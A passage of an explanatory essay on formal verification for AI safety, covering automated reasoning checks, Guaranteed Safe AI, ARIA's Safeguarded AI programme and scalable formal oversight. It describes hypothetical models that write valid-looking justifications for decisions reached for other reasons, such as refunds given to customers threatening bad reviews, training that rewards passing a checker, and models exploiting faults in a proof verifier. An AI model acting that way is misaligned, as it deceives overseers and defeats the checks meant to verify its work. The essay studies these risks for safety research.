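Vague words cause a different difficulty. The solver treats `unopened` as true or false and has no information about packaging. If a customer cut the tape but never lifted the lid, someone has to decide whether the kettle is unopened before the solver can apply the rule. The shop could define the term more exactly, such as by asking whether the seal is intact, but then the formal rule might differ from what customers understand by the written one. Words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" are even harder to formalise, because people often choose them to leave the decision until a case arises. HKU SPACE's *build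 verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a guide to using Amazon's product in finance, acknowledges that automated reasoning needs precise rules and doesn't suit subjective decisions that require human judgement.

Much good reasoning isn't deductive. Suppose a drug helps 90 per cent of patients with an infection, and a model concludes that it will probably help a particular patient. That inference is sensible, but "the drug will help this patient" doesn't follow from the premise, because the patient could be among the other 10 per cent. A system that searches for a premise to complete the argument could add "the drug helps every patient with this infection", which would make the argument valid but is false.

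Writing the probabilities into the logic solves only part of this. A solver can confirm that a calculation with given probabilities is right, but not that they are the right probabilities for the patient. If the drug helps only 30 per cent of patients over 80 and this patient is 85, the earlier conclusion no longer stands, although both figures are true. In deduction, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. In medicine, a valid derivation from selected facts can therefore be less useful than a doctor's judgement that considers all the relevant ones.

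### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

All these checks apply to the text that a model writes, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a shop's model tends to grant refunds to customers who threaten to post a bad review. It justifies one of these refunds by writing that the customer's kettle was unopened and came back within 30 days. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the model might have granted the refund even if they were false.

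There is some experimental evidence of such a gap. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite work by Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), who trained language models so that their written explanations conveyed a verifier's verdict, such as whether Lean had accepted a proof. The explanations could convey the verdict without reflecting how the model had reached its answer.

For a single decision under clear rules, it may not matter whether the model's stated argument is what led to its decision. If a model grants a customer a refund, for example, the shop owes the money as long as the argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

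The gap matters more when the rules leave room for choice. Suppose the policy also allows a refund after 30 days in "exceptional circumstances". The model could call the circumstances exceptional when a customer threatens a bad review and ordinary otherwise. Each argument would be valid, and a reviewer who read them one at a time might find nothing wrong. To detect the pattern, the reviewer would have to submit the same request with and without the threat and see whether the answer changed.

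Training a model to pass the checker could make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to how it decides. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to prefer reasoning that had passed VeriCoT over reasoning that had failed. Its pass rate rose from 22.9 to 26.8 per cent on biomedical questions and from 23.2 to 27.8 per cent on logic puzzles, but its share of correct answers changed by less than one percentage point on each. The experiment did not test whether training changed how accurately the reasoning described the model's actual decisions, which the pass rate does not measure.

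## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal to require proofs of whole systems

A model can give a valid argument for a decision it made for other reasons. One response is to disregard the argument and prove something about the effects of the model's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes this for AI systems that could do serious damage. The proposal would have developers show quantitatively how unlikely such damage is. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field.

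The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

This goes well beyond proving code correct. The zlib theorem states what two functions return, and it stays true whatever people do with the files. Whether an AI system will injure anyone also depends on machines, weather and people.

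### A heated tank

Suppose an AI system controls the temperature T of a chemical tank, which must never exceed 100 °C. Each minute it chooses to heat or cool the tank by up to 5 degrees. Call its choice h, which is negative for cooling. The engineers' world model is that the result can differ from the choice by up to 2 degrees:

T + h − 2 ≤ next T ≤ T + h + 2

The thermometer may also be wrong by up to 1 degree. A small program therefore lets a choice through only if

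reading + 1 + h + 2 ≤ 100

The true temperature is at most the reading plus 1, so the next temperature is at most 100. Some choice always passes, because cooling by 4 degrees is enough even when the tank is at 100 and the thermometer shows 101. So if the tank starts within the limit, it stays there. The proof holds however the AI system makes its choices, so the engineers don't need to understand how it works inside.

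If a cooling pipe bursts and the liquid warms by 12 degrees in a minute, the tank may overheat even though the proof is still valid, because the world model was wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. At level 3, experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, somebody has proved that it agrees with the basic laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications have a similar scale from 0 to 7. Handwritten rules for limited properties, such as the tank's temperature limit, are at level 3. A complete account of what people might want in every context would be at level 7.

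### The claim that there is no other way

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that provable safety is the only path that guarantees controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They also write that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems".

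The first claim is almost true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people can be extremely confident of safety, and other methods could produce the former. The claim about modelling is the important one, because the approach cannot work without adequate models.

Tegmark has since proposed making AGI illegal unless its developer can supply quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Drug companies get their figures from trials on patients, so the comparison supports a requirement weaker than proof.

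### When the world model may be wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that, given the world model, the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The proof gives no protection in that case, so the worst assumption is that harm is then certain:

P(harm) ≤ 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.010001

The overall bound is about 1 per cent. A better proof that limited failure to one in a billion would barely change that bound, but reducing the doubt about the model to 0.1 per cent would cut it almost tenfold.

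The real risk may be much smaller, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But an attacker will look for situations the model gets wrong, which makes the worst-case assumption more realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such attackers, which is partly why they want proofs instead of tests.

They give a related formula in a footnote. Suppose the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps, and the system is provably safe as long as the model is right. The system then stays safe throughout with a probability of at least

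(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε for the tank is one in 100,000 per minute, the formula guarantees at least a 98.6 per cent chance of safety over a day, but only 0.5 per cent over a year. The tank might well last the year without trouble, but the proof gives almost no assurance that it will.

Neither formula gives the size of the doubt, so the engineers have to estimate it from experience and tests. Very rare errors are hard to find by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the model fails in fewer than one case in a million, the engineers would need about three million independent cases without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues criticize safety testing for relying on strong assumptions about the conditions of use, but their own approach needs similar evidence for the world model. Their approach has the advantage of putting the assumptions in one place, where people can examine them and reuse the tested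 parts for other AI systems.

### What nobody can yet model, measure or define

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that adequate world models are out of reach for the most worrying uses of AI, at least in the near term. He notes that engineers already use formal verification in physical systems, but only to verify the software. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

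Living things are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting the risk that a machine for making DNA produces something harmful. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, with its about 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

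An accurate model also needs accurate starting data. Dickson cites a project at Google that took years to map about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest in a footnote that starting conditions can be inferred from observations, with cautious allowances for uncertainty, but Dickson regards obtaining them as one of the hardest and most expensive parts of modelling.

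Some harms are hard even to define. Requiring a chatbot to send only authentic photographs wouldn't prevent misinformation, because a real photograph with a false caption can mislead people. The developer also can't predict who will repost an answer, or where.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer may be able to check the proof but still not know whether the machine in front of them has the same circuits as the one in the proof. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine, so they would have to rely on inspectors with continuing access to the company's hardware and code.

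### Ranges, monitors and narrower claims

Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main reply is that a world model can be inexact and still contain no false statements. The tank's model predicts a range of temperatures rather than an exact one, and the proof allows for errors in the thermometer. Engineers therefore don't need complete data as long as they know how large the errors can be.

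This works for a tank, but a range can be too wide to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them. If the set for a pedestrian includes stepping into the road at any moment, a self-driving car could meet that requirement only by crawling, but if the set leaves that behaviour out, the proof doesn't cover it. For a new virus, any range that was certain to be right would probably include a disaster. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

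Ammann also argues that there are options between certainty and a rough estimate. A verifier might prove that two pieces of equipment never run at the same time, or that a temperature has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding its limit. It might also calculate an estimate that provably approaches the right value with more computing time, although the estimate at any given moment could still be wrong. Dickson considers a 1 per cent limit on the chance that a DNA machine makes a dangerous pathogen much less interesting than a proof that it never will. He is right about that case, because one failure could be catastrophic. But a grid operator whose present system fails more often would still benefit from a 1 per cent limit.

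Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the tank warms by 12 degrees in a minute when the model predicts at most 7, the monitor hands control to a simple backup that turns off the heat. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. The reader who commented on her post was therefore wrong to object that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But a monitor helps only if there is still time to recover, and there may be none once a virus has started to spread.

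Narrower claims avoid much of the difficulty. A commenter on Dickson's post complains that Dickson argues against proving arbitrary DNA harmless, when the proposals include machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Software could be proved to reject every DNA order that matches a list of forbidden sequences. The proof would need no model of the human body, but it would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

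Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to doubts about modelling. They argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a verifier needs more than an attacker does, because it has to cover every plan that could do harm, while an attacker needs accurate predictions for only one plan that works. An AI system might also make good predictions without having a model that people can read and audit.

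### ARIA's programme and its change of aim

The British research agency ARIA is spending £59 million to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple led its programme, Safeguarded AI, from its start in mid-2024. The plan was to build a gatekeeper that would let an AI system's decisions take effect only if they came with evidence that they met a specification. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as the intended test areas. Successful tests were also meant to help build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

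By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled a planned £18 million award for machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. The agency moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. The first round was meant to show a safer way of offering AI than an open chat service. ARIA had hypothesised that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but it writes that rapid progress disproved this.

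Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In May 2026 she published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*, which states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. An earlier version of ARIA's page promised "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". The programme now aims to make society more resilient by reducing the cost of verified software and infrastructure.

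Much of the work so far is groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, seven of them closed, that were to define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. A certificate is evidence that is easier to check than to find, and a small program can check it. For a system that should settle down, such as a power grid after a disturbance, the certificate can be a formula for a quantity that keeps falling until the system is stable. Ammann hopes to train neural networks to find such formulas where people can't write them by hand. Another team, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models. It is now working with companies to test possible uses.

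By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. It is also inviting proposals from further teams, at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. A separate team will attack the systems those teams verify. This work has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carried people.

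The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices among later applications, and describes Dickson's problem of matching a proof to the right system as unsolved. ARIA says it changed its aim because of the speed of AI progress, not because of the difficulty of modelling the world. But the programme has moved towards what Dickson thought realistic, which was verifying the software that runs important systems without guaranteeing how those systems will affect the world.

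### Scalable formal oversight

Some researchers now start from that narrower aim. Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term "scalable formal oversight" for using formal methods to check the work of capable AI systems that people may not be able to trust. Max von Hippel developed the idea into a list of research problems in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026). The problems centre on generated code, and people write the specification, as in vericoding. The rules of a programming language determine what code does, so a proof about the code needs no model of weather or biology.

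Von Hippel acknowledges that a program may have every property people specified and still be dangerous in a way they didn't think of. The model may also exploit a fault in the verifier, a risk the false Collatz disproof illustrates, and he and a colleague have begun searching Lean for such faults. Many tasks also don't involve writing code. In a shorter letter, *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel adds that formal oversight won't stop a model from teaching somebody to make a chemical weapon, or prevent companies from using correct software for risky purposes, such as military operations or betting on house prices. Formal oversight also costs more than having no safety system, so the companies that run models, and people who run open ones themselves, may not want to pay for it.

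Von Hippel considers specification the most serious gap. Nobody has come close to making specifications easy to write, and he thinks the whole research programme probably depends on doing so. A commenter replied, and Von Hippel agreed, that better tools would only move the difficulty, since people would still have to judge whether a specification matches the world.

Von Hippel co-founded a company that works on autoformalization, so he has a commercial interest in the field. He still claims much less than Tegmark and Omohundro do, arguing only that the method solves some problems for which he knows of nothing better. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for other AI safety work.

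### Could better proof tools make AI more dangerous?

Work on proof tools may also make models better programmers. A reader asked von Hippel whether this could do more harm than good by increasing the abilities of models whose aims differ from what their developers intended. Von Hippel said this concerned him. He expects AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years anyway and wants formal methods to be ready by then, but he acknowledged that he might be "disastrously wrong".

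ARIA wants its tools to improve models' formal reasoning. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that AI companies could train their models on the agency's open-source toolkit, with a proof checker supplying the feedback. He said this would benefit both sides, because better models would make the tools more valuable.

Nobody has measured how much training on proofs improves a model's other abilities, so the size of the risk is unknown. Public research may add little to it, because general coding agents already solved nearly all of Lwin's theorem tests without special tools. However, attackers can use a more capable model as soon as they have access to it, while a hospital or water company gets no protection from verified software until it has replaced its vulnerable programs.
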